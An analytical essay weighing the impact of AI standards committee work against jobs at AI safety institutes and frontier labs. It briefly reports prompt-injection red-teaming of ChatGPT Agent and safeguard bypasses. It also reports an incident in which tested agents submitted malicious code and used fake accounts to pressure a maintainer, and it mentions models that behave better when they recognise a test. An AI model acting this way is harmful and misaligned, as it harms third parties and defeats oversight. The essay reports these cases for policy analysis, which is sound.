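- He was leading a preliminary work item in SC 42 on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. A preliminary work item is an idea that the committee is exploring before it decides whether to start a full project.

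Before working on AI standards, Gealy spent fifteen years in the space industry, where his work included testing spacecraft and managing risk and quality. He helped test and launch resupply craft for the International Space Station, according to an OECD profile also titled *James Gealy*. That experience is unusually relevant to a standard on risk management, so a newcomer with a general interest in AI safety shouldn't assume she could follow the same path.

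Public sources don't show how he got the posts or who else wanted them. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a committee appoints its convenors for up to three years at a time, and whoever proposes a new project nominates someone to lead it. One way to lead a project in SC 42 is therefore to persuade a national body to propose it.

It is also unclear how long he waited. The European risk management project began in April 2024, so by May 2026 he could have been leading it for two years at most. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that JTC 21 dates from June 2021, so nobody had three years' experience there when the project started. The average chair at 3GPP or the IETF attended their first meeting 13 or 14 years ago, but that figure is a poor guide to such a young committee, and it includes time already spent as chair.

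The second case is Small Business Standards, an organisation that holds the convenor's post in the working group that wrote EN 18286. Its EU grant probably makes it easier to keep someone in a demanding post for several years, which few safety organisations could afford.

### What a post proves

These cases show that people outside the large technology companies can get access to the draft and the agenda, but not which clauses would have been different if someone else had been in their place.

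An ordinary member takes nobody's place, but someone else would presumably have helped to lead the risk management draft if Gealy had not. With an engineer from another safety organisation in the role, the text might have turned out much the same, but an employee of a company that sells high-risk AI systems might have made dozens of small wording choices differently. To estimate how much difference Gealy made, we would need to know who would have taken the role, and nobody seems to have said.

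It is hard to infer one delegate's influence from the text of a standard. Article 17 of the AI Act already requires quality management to be proportionate to the size of the provider, so if EN 18286 turned out to be easy on small companies, we couldn't assume the convenor was responsible. The enquiry draft on risk management has an annex about criteria for acceptable risk, which is the kind of thing SaferAI would want, but any competent group would have had to cover the subject because the Act requires providers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. We also don't know whether Gealy supported moving the catalogue of risks out of the standard, or whether he held his post by then. As an editor, he would have had to carry out the group's decision whether or not he agreed with it.

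For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Gornet and Herman attended JTC 21 meetings and interviewed 16 experts, who described the committee as highly diplomatic and generally short of people to do the work. *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (Gornet, 2025), a doctoral thesis that draws on the interviews, reports that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts struggle to find time and money. A delegate who works alone has to do everything a team would share. Teams also make it even harder to attribute influence to one delegate, because the person who proposes a sentence in a meeting may be presenting the work of several colleagues.

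Gornet also warns that the main AI trustworthiness standard could largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. If so, much of its text would be the same whoever edited it, and any one delegate would have less influence.

The interviews are better evidence about working conditions than about influence, because people tend to remember the arguments they won and each of the 16 interviewees saw only part of the process.

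### What would count as evidence

To show that a delegate changed a clause, we would ideally have three kinds of evidence. Successive drafts would show when the wording changed. The comment log would show who first proposed the change and whether anyone else asked for something similar. Interviews with people who opposed the change would help establish what they would have done without her. If a company's expert says he would have blocked a clause on near misses had she not suggested a narrower version, that is more convincing than the same claim from her, because he has no reason to exaggerate her influence.

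JTC 21 could deliberately run the experiment that the IETF ran by accident. It could hide the source of a randomly chosen half of the comments from the project editor, then check whether the editor accepted more comments from large countries when the country's name was visible. This would measure the effect of the name, but not the effect of speaking up in meetings.

Outsiders can do very little to trace changes in a standard to individual delegates, because the committee's records are confidential. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the agendas and minutes of working group 2, the European Commission's digital department replied that it does not receive them directly. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have helped small businesses and societal groups take part, but a report on participation would not show who changed a clause.

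Anyone willing to pay can compare the enquiry draft of EN 18286 with the published standard. The comparison shows what changed between October 2025 and July 2026, but not who asked for it. If a consumer group or trade union published its comments, a researcher could look for matching changes, although several countries might have made the same point. The comparison would also miss decisions the drafting group made before the enquiry.

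A member could collect better evidence. Before each meeting, she could write down which of her proposals she expected to succeed without her, then ask a few colleagues afterwards what they would have done if she had been absent. Her notes would still be biased, but less so than an account she wrote from memory three years later.

### A newcomer's chance of leading a draft

Influence over the wording probably lies with a small minority of the committee. At the IETF, working group chairs make up between 6% and 10% of active participants, according to *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023), and the area directors above them make up less than 1%. The earlier estimate that at most five people on a national committee write the standards fits this pattern. These figures don't measure how much of the text would change if those people were replaced,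 so they are better evidence that a few people do most of the drafting than that a few people decide what the standard requires.

Leadership posts are less scarce in JTC 21 than at the older organisations. JTC 21 has 35 documents under development and a little over 200 registered experts, so about one expert in six would lead a document if each had one leader and nobody led two. That share is much higher than the 3% at 3GPP and the IETF, partly because leading a single document is a smaller job than chairing a working group.

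A newcomer's chances are lower because most of those posts are taken, and the October 2025 measures favour people who are already active. Her best openings are probably second versions of the standards, editorial teams that have lost members and new projects in SC 42. A reasonable guess is that someone with the right technical background who attends nearly every meeting has a one in ten chance of leading or editing a document within three years. The chance is close to zero for someone who can spare only a day a month.

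Even a small chance of becoming an editor might matter a lot if editors have far more influence than other members. Suppose an editor settles 20 points of wording that matter for safety, and whoever would otherwise have been editor would have settled 14 of them the same way. The editor then accounts for 6 changes, compared with the 2.4 technical changes estimated earlier for a delegate who only comments. A one in ten chance of becoming editor would add 0.6 changes to a newcomer's expected contribution, or 1.6 if the alternative editor would have settled only 4 points the same way.

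On these invented numbers, most of a newcomer's expected effect still comes from her work as an ordinary member, so she shouldn't join mainly in the hope of becoming an editor. But a safety-minded delegate who already edits a draft should find out who would take over before she leaves for another job.

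## What a changed clause is worth

The estimates so far count changes to the text, but one change can be worth a great deal and another nothing. A clause prevents harm only if it makes companies do something safer than they would have done without it. We can estimate its worth, the w in the earlier formula, as:

**w = n × h × t**

Here n is the number of companies that act differently because of the clause, h is the harm each of them prevents per year, and t is the number of years the clause is in force and still works. If the clause makes some companies less careful, the harm they cause counts against it.

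Nobody seems to have good figures for any of the three. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST’s AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) lists a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called "Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards". Judging by its title, the research seems to be at an early stage. We can still work out what makes each number larger or smaller.

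### What the European Commission would have caught

The Commission assesses every AI Act standard before citing it. If a delegate closes a gap that the Commission's reviewers would have found anyway, she saves time but does not change the final content.

The reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that a standard should fit EU law without interpreting it or needlessly repeating it, and that its tests should be reproducible and make compliance objectively verifiable. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. That could count against even a sensible clause, such as one requiring testers to have five years' experience. Quality management is presumably an exception, since Article 17 of the Act is about how a company runs itself.

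When officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of the main problems they found was how the standards fitted together. Suppose a delegate had noticed in January that two drafts used the same term differently. The officials would probably have found the mismatch a few weeks later anyway, so her comment would have saved the group those weeks.

The time saved can be much longer. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17, so that standard would not have given presumption of conformity there even if no delegate had opposed borrowing it. But a delegate who opposed it early could have shortened a dispute that delayed the project by more than a year.

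Other people can correct a standard even after citation. The European Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. If CEN and CENELEC deliver a standard that falls short, the Commission can also consider writing its own technical rules, called "common specifications", though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so. These remedies are probably too slow and political for a small technical flaw, but they make it more likely that somebody would eventually fix a serious gap without the extra delegate.

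The earlier estimate was 2.4 technical changes. If the Commission would have caught 40% of the gaps those changes address, about 1.4 of the changes still depend on the delegate.

### Which companies the clause covers

JTC 21's standards for the AI Act cover high-risk systems, and recent amendments narrow their reach a little. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets all small and medium-sized companies, not just the very smallest, meet the quality management duty in a simplified way. It also lets the Commission limit some requirements for products that other EU laws already regulate just as strictly. But it requires the Commission to request further standards for such products, based partly on the AI Act standards the Commission has already cited, so a good clause could end up in several documents.

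The larger limit is that people usually associate the gravest risks, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, with frontier models. In the EU, the most capable of these fall under the rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their developers can show that they comply by using the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to approve such codes by a formal legal act, on the grounds that they have limited legal effect.

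Signatories to the Code commit to more than a standard would normally require. A sample safety framework from METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, quotes signatories' commitment to a "state-of-the-art" framework. The Code defines this as one that "goes beyond best practice." A consensus standard usually records best practice, so following one might not meet that commitment. The AI Act allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose models, but the Commission would have to request them first. Unlike the Code, these standards would give a presumption of conformity.

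A JTC 21 clause can still affect frontier models indirectly. If a company builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model, it has to test the tool because it is a high-risk system. The company may then ask the model's developer for more information, but its questions are unlikely to change how the developer trains the model or decides whether to release it.

Developers may also borrow from standards voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach to frontier risks as "informed" by standards including ISO 42001. This is weak evidence of influence, because OpenAI could have written the same sentence if the standard had only confirmed what the company already did.

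For a delegate who worries mainly about frontier models, h may therefore be close to zero for most of the clauses she could change in JTC 21. Someone who worries about faulty AI in hiring or medical devices would estimate h very differently.

### INCITS 594 and other work on frontier models

The most direct opportunity for a standards expert who cares about frontier models is INCITS 594, a planned American standard called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits INCITS, announced it on 16 June 2026 in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*. The standard is meant to cover every stage of managing the risks that the most advanced general-purpose systems may pose to public safety and security, including new cyber and biological threats.

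The announcement invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to take part. It gave no publication date, and by early December INCITS did not appear to have released a draft. If the group is still writing, a newcomer could propose whole clauses, which is no longer possible for most of the delayed JTC 21 drafts.

There is no public list of who is drafting the text. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project in the announcement and moderated a session on it at ANSI's July summit, with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. An Anthropic employee also spoke at the summit that day, according to ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026). These people may or may not be involved in the drafting.

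In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a letter about a planned standard on testing AI, the Frontier Model Forum describes itself as an "industry-supported non-profit" that draws on its member companies' expertise. OpenAI helped found the Forum and takes part in SC 42, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. The companies that INCITS 594 would cover may therefore have considerable influence over it. They also know the most about how frontier models fail, so a standard written without them would probably be worse.

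The group can build on existing work. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares such policies with international risk management standards and looks for ways each could strengthen the other. Any competent group would use this material, so a delegate who only pointed the committee to it would be easy to replace.

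At the July summit, speakers discussed harder problems:

- how to use capability thresholds and threat models when there is no data yet on real accidents
- how general the wording should be if it is to last
- how to certify a system that its developer keeps retraining

Somebody who has worked on these problems could add much more.

INCITS 594 may also have competition. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were exploring a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers. They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). If the body enforced INCITS 594 on its members, a clause in that standard could matter more than anything in JTC 21, but if it wrote its own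 rules, companies might ignore INCITS 594.

### The new dates and how fast a clause ages

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, to December 2027, except those for AI inside regulated products, which they postponed by 12 months, to August 2028. The EU blamed both the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Some systems will be exempt for longer. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 might never have to apply the clause to that version. Many AI products change so often that the exemption will be short, but a company could put off a useful redesign to keep the exemption.

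According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Commission first proposed the new dates as the latest the rules could start, with an earlier start possible once standards and guidance were ready. Under that plan, a delegate who helped finish a standard three months sooner might have brought the rules forward by up to three months. The final dates are fixed, so she can no longer do that, but she can still give companies more time to prepare and make another postponement a little less likely.

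The technology changes while companies wait. Schlenoff, who heads NIST's AI standards division, describes a shift from chatbots in late 2022 to agents that carry out tasks on their own in 2024 and 2025. In his slides, he calls governance approaches built for older, predictive AI "brittle" for agents and says that no consensus standards for agents exist yet.

Suppose a working group settles a clause at the end of 2026, and the clause loses half its value every two years. By December 2027 it will have lost 27%. If a revised version replaces it four years later, the clause will have provided an average of about 39% of its original annual value over those four years. A clause that takes ten years to lose half its value would provide 82% over the same period.

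A duty to record near misses should stay relevant for a long time, because it doesn't depend on how the system works. A clause that names a particular benchmark could be out of date before the rules apply. Someone who expects the most serious AI accidents to happen before 2028 should place a low value on even a durable JTC 21 clause, since few companies will have to act on it by then.

### Whether standards move the leading developers

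A common criticism of standards is that they spread existing good practice without changing what the best companies do. This is plausible because committees include experts from leading companies, who can describe what their employers already do and have strong reason to resist a clause that would require much more. The resulting standard mostly changes companies that were behind.

Raising this floor can matter a great deal, depending on how the harm occurs. In hiring, harm depends on how many people a faulty system screens, so improving a hundred ordinary providers may do more good than improving the best one.

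For frontier models, the value of a changed clause depends on the threat. Suppose ten companies offer equally capable models. Three block 80% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, and the other seven block 40%. If a standard raises those seven to 60%, an attacker who tries one of the least protected models once gets help 40% of the time instead of 60%. But if one of the seven ignores the standard, the attacker can use that company's model and still get help 60% of the time. If the threat is that the most advanced developer loses control of a model it is testing internally, raising the other companies' standards does nothing to prevent it.

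Leading developers can also weaken their safety commitments. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the top three companies have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years, with no outside standard to stop them. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, and its argument supports those better than voluntary standards. A developer willing to drop its own promise could also stop following INCITS 594, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer required it.

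### How a delegate can do harm

A delegate with good intentions can make a standard worse, most simply by delaying it. If she keeps a dispute going for two months and the standard is still ready well before December 2027, she may have wasted only her colleagues' time. If the standard misses that date, companies will have to work out compliance on their own, or legislators may postpone the rules again. The last postponement was 16 months, so a 1% chance of causing another like it is an expected loss of about five days of protection across every system it covered.

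A weak clause can do more damage than a missing one, because it can give a company a defence it wouldn't otherwise have. Suppose the AI Act requires appropriate testing, and an authority thinks this means outside testing for a certain medical system. The delegate proposes a clause that requires outside testers, but settles for "testing by competent staff". Once the standard is cited, a company that uses only its own staff is presumed to conform on that point, and the authority has to prove that internal testing wasn't enough. If the system injures someone, a court might also treat following the standard as a sign that the company took reasonable care.

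Before accepting a compromise, the delegate can ask whether a company that does only what the clause requires would be safer than one that has to satisfy the Act without it. If not, she should try to have the clause deleted. Alternatively, she could ask the group not to list it in the annex on presumption of conformity as covering the Act's requirement. The clause would then remain as advice, but companies that followed it would not be presumed to meet that requirement.

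She might also lock in a method too early. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes how legislators may entrench ineffective policies if they act too soon and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. Committees face the same problem. If a standard requires a particular test for dangerous capabilities and developers learn to train their models to pass it, companies will keep paying for the test after it has stopped working. They may also drop a better test that the standard doesn't mention.

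The UK's AI Security Institute is trying to develop the methods before anyone makes them formal requirements. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the institute acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It plans to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and does not seek to impose requirements. This lowers the risk of locking in a bad method, but companies can ignore the guidance in the meantime.

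A delegate may still have reason to speak up when she is unsure, because if she stays quiet, the group may adopt a weak clause or an immature test that someone else proposes. She can do a lot of good by talking the group out of a bad clause, even though the finished standard won't show it.

### A vague clause and a testable one

A clause requiring a company to test its AI system can be vague or testable. A vague clause might read, "The provider shall take appropriate measures to test the system before release." A testable clause might read, "The provider shall test each new version on cases that nobody used to develop it. It shall set an acceptable failure rate before the test, record every failure, and withhold the version if it exceeds that rate."

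An inspector can check compliance with the testable clause by asking for the test cases, the record of failures and the date the company set its limit. Under the vague clause, a company could show almost any test and call it appropriate. Even under the testable clause, a company could choose easy cases or a generous limit, and a system that passes the tests may behave differently in use.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare each clause with having no clause. It assumes the standard applies to 200 companies for five years, and 120 of them already test well. Each company that starts testing well prevents 0.05 units of harm a year, and each company that already tests well but cuts back to the minimum causes the same amount.

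| | Vague clause | Testable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that start testing well | 8 | 56 |
| Years for which the testing works | 5 | 4 |
| Harm prevented | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| Careful companies that cut back | 10 | 20 |
| Harm caused over five years | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Net value | −0.5 | 6.2 |

The vague clause does slightly more harm than good in this example, because it leads few companies to improve and lets some careful ones relax. More companies cut back under the testable clause, since a clear minimum is easier to aim for, but many more improve.

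If the draft would otherwise contain the vague clause, replacing it with the testable one is worth 6.7 units. That gain depends heavily on how long the method works. If developers learned to defeat the test after one year, the testable clause would have a net value of −2.2, worse than the vague one. With these numbers, the testable clause is the better choice only if the method works for at least 19 months.

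The Commission's review reduces the delegate's share of that value. The vague clause leaves a lot of room for arbitrary choices, so the reviewers might well send it back. If there is a 50% chance that they would send it back and the group would then write something as good as the testable clause, the change is worth about 3.4 units. A delegate who makes the change ten percentage points more likely to succeed then adds about 0.3 units.

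No public authority has to approve the content of an American standard before publication, so without her, a vague clause in INCITS 594 would be more likely to survive. But companies are also freer to ignore that standard. If only 20 of the 56 companies that would improve under the testable clause followed it voluntarily, they would prevent 4.0 units of harm over four years. If the 20 careful companies still cut back, the clause would do more harm than good.

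## Working at an AI safety institute or a frontier AI company instead

Someone who can turn a vague testing clause into a testable one could probably also test AI systems, and a government AI safety institute or a frontier AI company might hire her to do it. The earlier formula subtracts the counterfactual value of that job as A. We can judge each job as we judged the committee, by asking which decisions one person can affect, who would get the post otherwise, how soon the work has an effect, and what could go wrong.

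### Staff, pay and access at the two institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test powerful AI models, often before public release. Developers give them access voluntarily. The American centre recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The British figures in the table come from The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute's website and its job advertisement for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The American figures come from an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and three pages by NIST, CAISI's parent organisation: *Apply on USAJobs*, *Careers at CAISI* and *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

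| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 | No published figure |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Pay | Up to £145,000, except for senior leaders | $120,579 to $195,200 for a research scientist (December 2025) |
| Hiring | Advertising posts in August 2026 | None of its six teams hiring at the end of September 2026 |
| Access before release | Leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos | Agreements with several leading developers; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models |

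The New York Times reported in May that the British institute had roughly 100 staff, but according to the institute's website, it has more than 100 technical staff in addition to its policy and operations teams.

We can roughly estimate the size of CAISI's technical staff from its budget. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full cost of a technical employee there at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people if the centre spent nothing on computing or outside contracts. A government loan raised its funds to about $15 million in the 2026 financial year, enough for 42 people. IFP thinks the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it.

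### A flaw that OpenAI fixed in a day

In July 2025 a CAISI team attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users, and found two new security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The testers first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an AI agent into following someone else's instructions, and the combination worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

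Standards take years to finish, so a tester can see results far sooner than a delegate. But her work adds less than the full value of the fix, because someone else might have found the flaws later. The CAISSI team gave users three months of extra protection if another outside tester would have reported the flaws in October, and did much more good if a criminal would have found them first.

From May to August that year, British testers worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, sending more than a dozen detailed reports and meeting OpenAI's staff about once a week. OpenAI gave them access an attacker wouldn't have, including to versions of its models with some guardrails removed and to the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI then retrained some of its filters and fixed faults in the product's configuration. Both organisations had reason to present the collaboration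 as a success, but OpenAI's account is specific enough to show that a small team can change a widely used product.

Such fixes may not last. The New York Times reported that by May 2026 the British institute's red team had broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and got hacking tips from it in about six hours. The testers have to start again with each new model, whereas a duty to record near misses could stay useful for a decade.

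Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model that does badly. The New York Times also reported that the British researchers do not receive information about how developers train their models. But the AI Security Institute says developers give it "privileged access to their development approaches", so they may share their general methods without the details.

Senior staff at an institute can influence decisions outside the companies, but a newly hired tester would have to persuade them first. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, was already the Prime Minister's AI adviser when she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute's directors can also put their views to the Prime Minister in public,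 as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

### Who would get the institute post otherwise

The top salaries at the two institutes are almost the same, since £145,000 was worth about $195,000 in May. AI companies pay far more. Researchers who join one straight from a PhD often earn twice the cap on most US government salaries, according to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If that cap is the $195,200 in the table, that would be about $390,000. The New York Times reported that many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

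Low pay makes a skilled tester harder to replace, much as the lack of pay does for a committee delegate. But whoever took the job at that salary in her place would probably also care about safety, unlike some of the people who might replace her on a committee, so they would try to do much the same work, if less well.

The British institute will probably hire more people. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the institute has more money than suitable applicants, a good tester may fill a post that would otherwise stay empty. She can ask how long the post has been open to help judge whether that is likely.

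An outsider can't get a job at CAISI while none of its teams is hiring. In December 2025 the centre was inviting guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, but that offer may have lapsed. The hiring stop also means that a current employee would do more harm to the centre by leaving. If it has about 30 technical staff and can't replace one who leaves, it would lose about 3% of its technical capacity.

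### What can go wrong at an institute

CAISI's recent history shows how politics can reduce the value of good technical work. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In June a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (*CAISI Letter*, 2026) cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its test results. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing them and still had no permanent leader. The administration was also planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

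Some observers told the Associated Press that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more attention and money, while others feared officials might soften its findings to suit the industry. Developers can still receive results in private, so a tester may get a flaw fixed. But other companies, customers and standards committees can't learn from unpublished results.

The British institute has more stable support, but it also depends on the companies' goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. An employee who argued publicly for strict rules might make a developer slower to give the institute access to its next model.

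Testing can also cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. On 28 July 2026 the British institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* says that agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The institute had given them open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. It later reported that a model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who ran it, but that no harm resulted. A tester's mistake can reach the outside world the same day, whereas other experts and a public enquiry can catch a delegate's mistake in a draft.

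### Which company decisions staff can reach

A safety researcher at a frontier company can work on the model itself. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* (2026) mostly argues for spreading safety staff across the economy, but it concedes that some work has to happen inside the developers. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs the model's internals, saved copies from different stages of training, and a lot of computing power. Most of that is available only at the companies.

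There don't seem to be current public headcounts for the companies' safety teams, and any figure would depend on whether it included people working on security, misuse filters or policy. The essay's guess is that only a few dozen people anywhere do fundamental work on securing AI infrastructure, so someone with that skill would be hard to replace. This work includes protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

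High pay and the chance to work on the newest models attract strong applicants to the better-known kinds of safety research, so the runner-up for a job is probably close to her in ability. The two may differ more in how willing they are to tell a manager that a model isn't ready.

Most safety staff make smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run or how to design a filter, and supply evidence for the decisions executives make. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced one of the largest such decisions on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of building a model) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted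 the delay.

Six days earlier, Axios had reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Worried staff may have caused the delay, but Amodei may have decided before the report appeared, or for reasons of his own. The report is better evidence that safety concerns are common among staff, so one more worried employee may add little.

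If a researcher's results made the six-week delay five percentage points more likely, her expected contribution would be about two days of delay. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the whole delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so her 5% share would be about three hours. That is far less than "she helped delay a frontier model by six weeks" suggests, though it could still matter if the danger affects everyone. The estimate also leaves out whatever Anthropic's staff do to make the model safer during the six weeks, which was the purpose of the delay.

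### Whether safety work inside companies does net harm

Some people think she shouldn't take such a job at all. Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, from early 2024, argued that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good on average. Ellen says they can't find general ways to contain AI systems as fast as other engineers make those systems more complex and connect them to more things. Ellen also argues that their work helps the companies. Methods for inspecting and aligning a model also make it a better product, research on dangerous capabilities can give others ideas for building them, and a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers and reassure politicians. Managers under competitive pressure can also move safety staff to commercial projects.

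80,000 Hours replied in the comments that it disagreed, and that working at one of these companies could be the best step for some of its readers, even outside the safety teams. In its longer article on the subject, which Ellen quotes, it argues that a leading but careful company could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, that staff gain useful skills and contacts, and that the line between safety research and capabilities research is blurry. It also tells readers to take "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm.

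Ellen thought that advice was inconsistent with a job board that listed the companies' jobs, including product engineering, as "handpicked" ways to help. Many readers would click on a job without reading the article. 80,000 Hours could answer this objection without changing its view of the jobs by putting the warning next to each listing, as Ellen suggested.

Another commenter argued that if a safety-minded applicant refuses the job, someone less skilled and less concerned about safety will take it. The company will still use its safety team for publicity, the commenter said, and it will have one fewer employee warning colleagues about the risks.

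That argument can hold even if Ellen is right about the work itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the applicant's research would prevent 10 units of harm and cause 12 by making the product more attractive, while the runner-up's would prevent 7 and cause 10. The applicant would do 2 units of net harm and the runner-up 3, so the world would be 1 unit better off if the applicant took the job. If she were so good that her research caused 15 units of harm while still preventing 10, her net harm would be 5 and she should leave the job to the runner-up.

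Ellen answers that people shouldn't decide one at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community might see that the work was harmful and begin to restrict it. In the example, leaving the post empty does no harm, so it is better than hiring either candidate. This is like Parfit's point about acts that matter only as a set. But a boycott would have to leave posts empty, and companies that pay this well could probably fill most of them. It might work for a few rare specialists.

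The main disagreement is therefore about how the companies would behave without safety-minded staff. Events since 2024 give each side some support. Anthropic's six-week delay is hard to reconcile with the view that competition always wins, but it is a small concession. The commenter who made the replaceability argument also expected employees to speak out once the systems became dangerous. Staff have now described their fears to Axios, though that is much easier than giving up a job to stop a project.

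An applicant can narrow the question by asking what the company would do with her results. Testing whether a model hides its abilities from evaluators gives the company little to sell, but making the model more obedient may improve both safety and sales. In that case, she would need to judge which effect is larger.

### One more researcher when AI does the research

AI now does part of the work she would be applying for. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours.

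AI agents could raise or lower the value of one more researcher. Suppose she would do research worth 10 units a year and the runner-up for the job would do 9. If agents triple what each can do, the gap grows from 1 unit to 3. If agents instead handle the parts she was better at, both might reach 30 and her advantage would disappear. She is more likely to keep her advantage if she is better at choosing questions or noticing that a result is wrong than if she only writes code faster.

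Computing power may also become scarcer than people. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $528,000 over a year of 220 working days. That is more than IFP's figure of $350,000 for a technical employee at CAISI. If a team's computing budget is fixed, a new colleague's share comes partly from what the others would have used.

Some tasks should stay with people for longer. Someone has to check whether an AI system's safety research is honest, especially when it concerns that system or its successor. Committees also need a person who can win colleagues' trust and persuade a national body to support a clause, no matter how much of the drafting an AI does.

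If AI agents will do most safety research by 2029, a researcher's best chance to affect how they do it is in the next two years. A delegate who starts now will see few results from the AI Act standards before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

### What employers say a hire is worth

There seems to be no recent survey in which AI safety organisations put a money value on an extra hire. The closest is from 2018, when 80,000 Hours asked leaders of organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, how much money would make up for losing a recent hire for three years. For a senior hire, the average answer was more than a million dollars.

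That figure is a poor guide to a job in 2026. Only some of the organisations surveyed worked on AI safety, and neither government institute existed yet. The leaders were also valuing people they had already chosen and trained. Losing one of them would hurt an organisation more than hiring its second choice instead of its first, and an applicant needs to know the size of that smaller loss. Employers also have an obvious reason to think highly of their own work. A more useful survey would ask hiring managers how much they would pay to get their first choice rather than their second.

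### How institutes feed into standards

Someone who tests AI systems may influence standards without joining a committee. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that institutes are well placed to help because they have technical experts, the credibility of a government body and links with one another. Their involvement was still fairly limited in August 2024.

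Standards work has since become a more explicit part of the job. CAISI's Partnerships team is supposed to help develop voluntary standards and deal with international standards bodies, and an international network of institutes has published key practices for measuring AI, according to NIST. If a researcher at the British institute shows that models recognise a common safety test and behave better during it, a delegate in SC 42 can use the result to argue for a different test. The researcher is then harder to replace than the delegate, since anyone can cite a published result.

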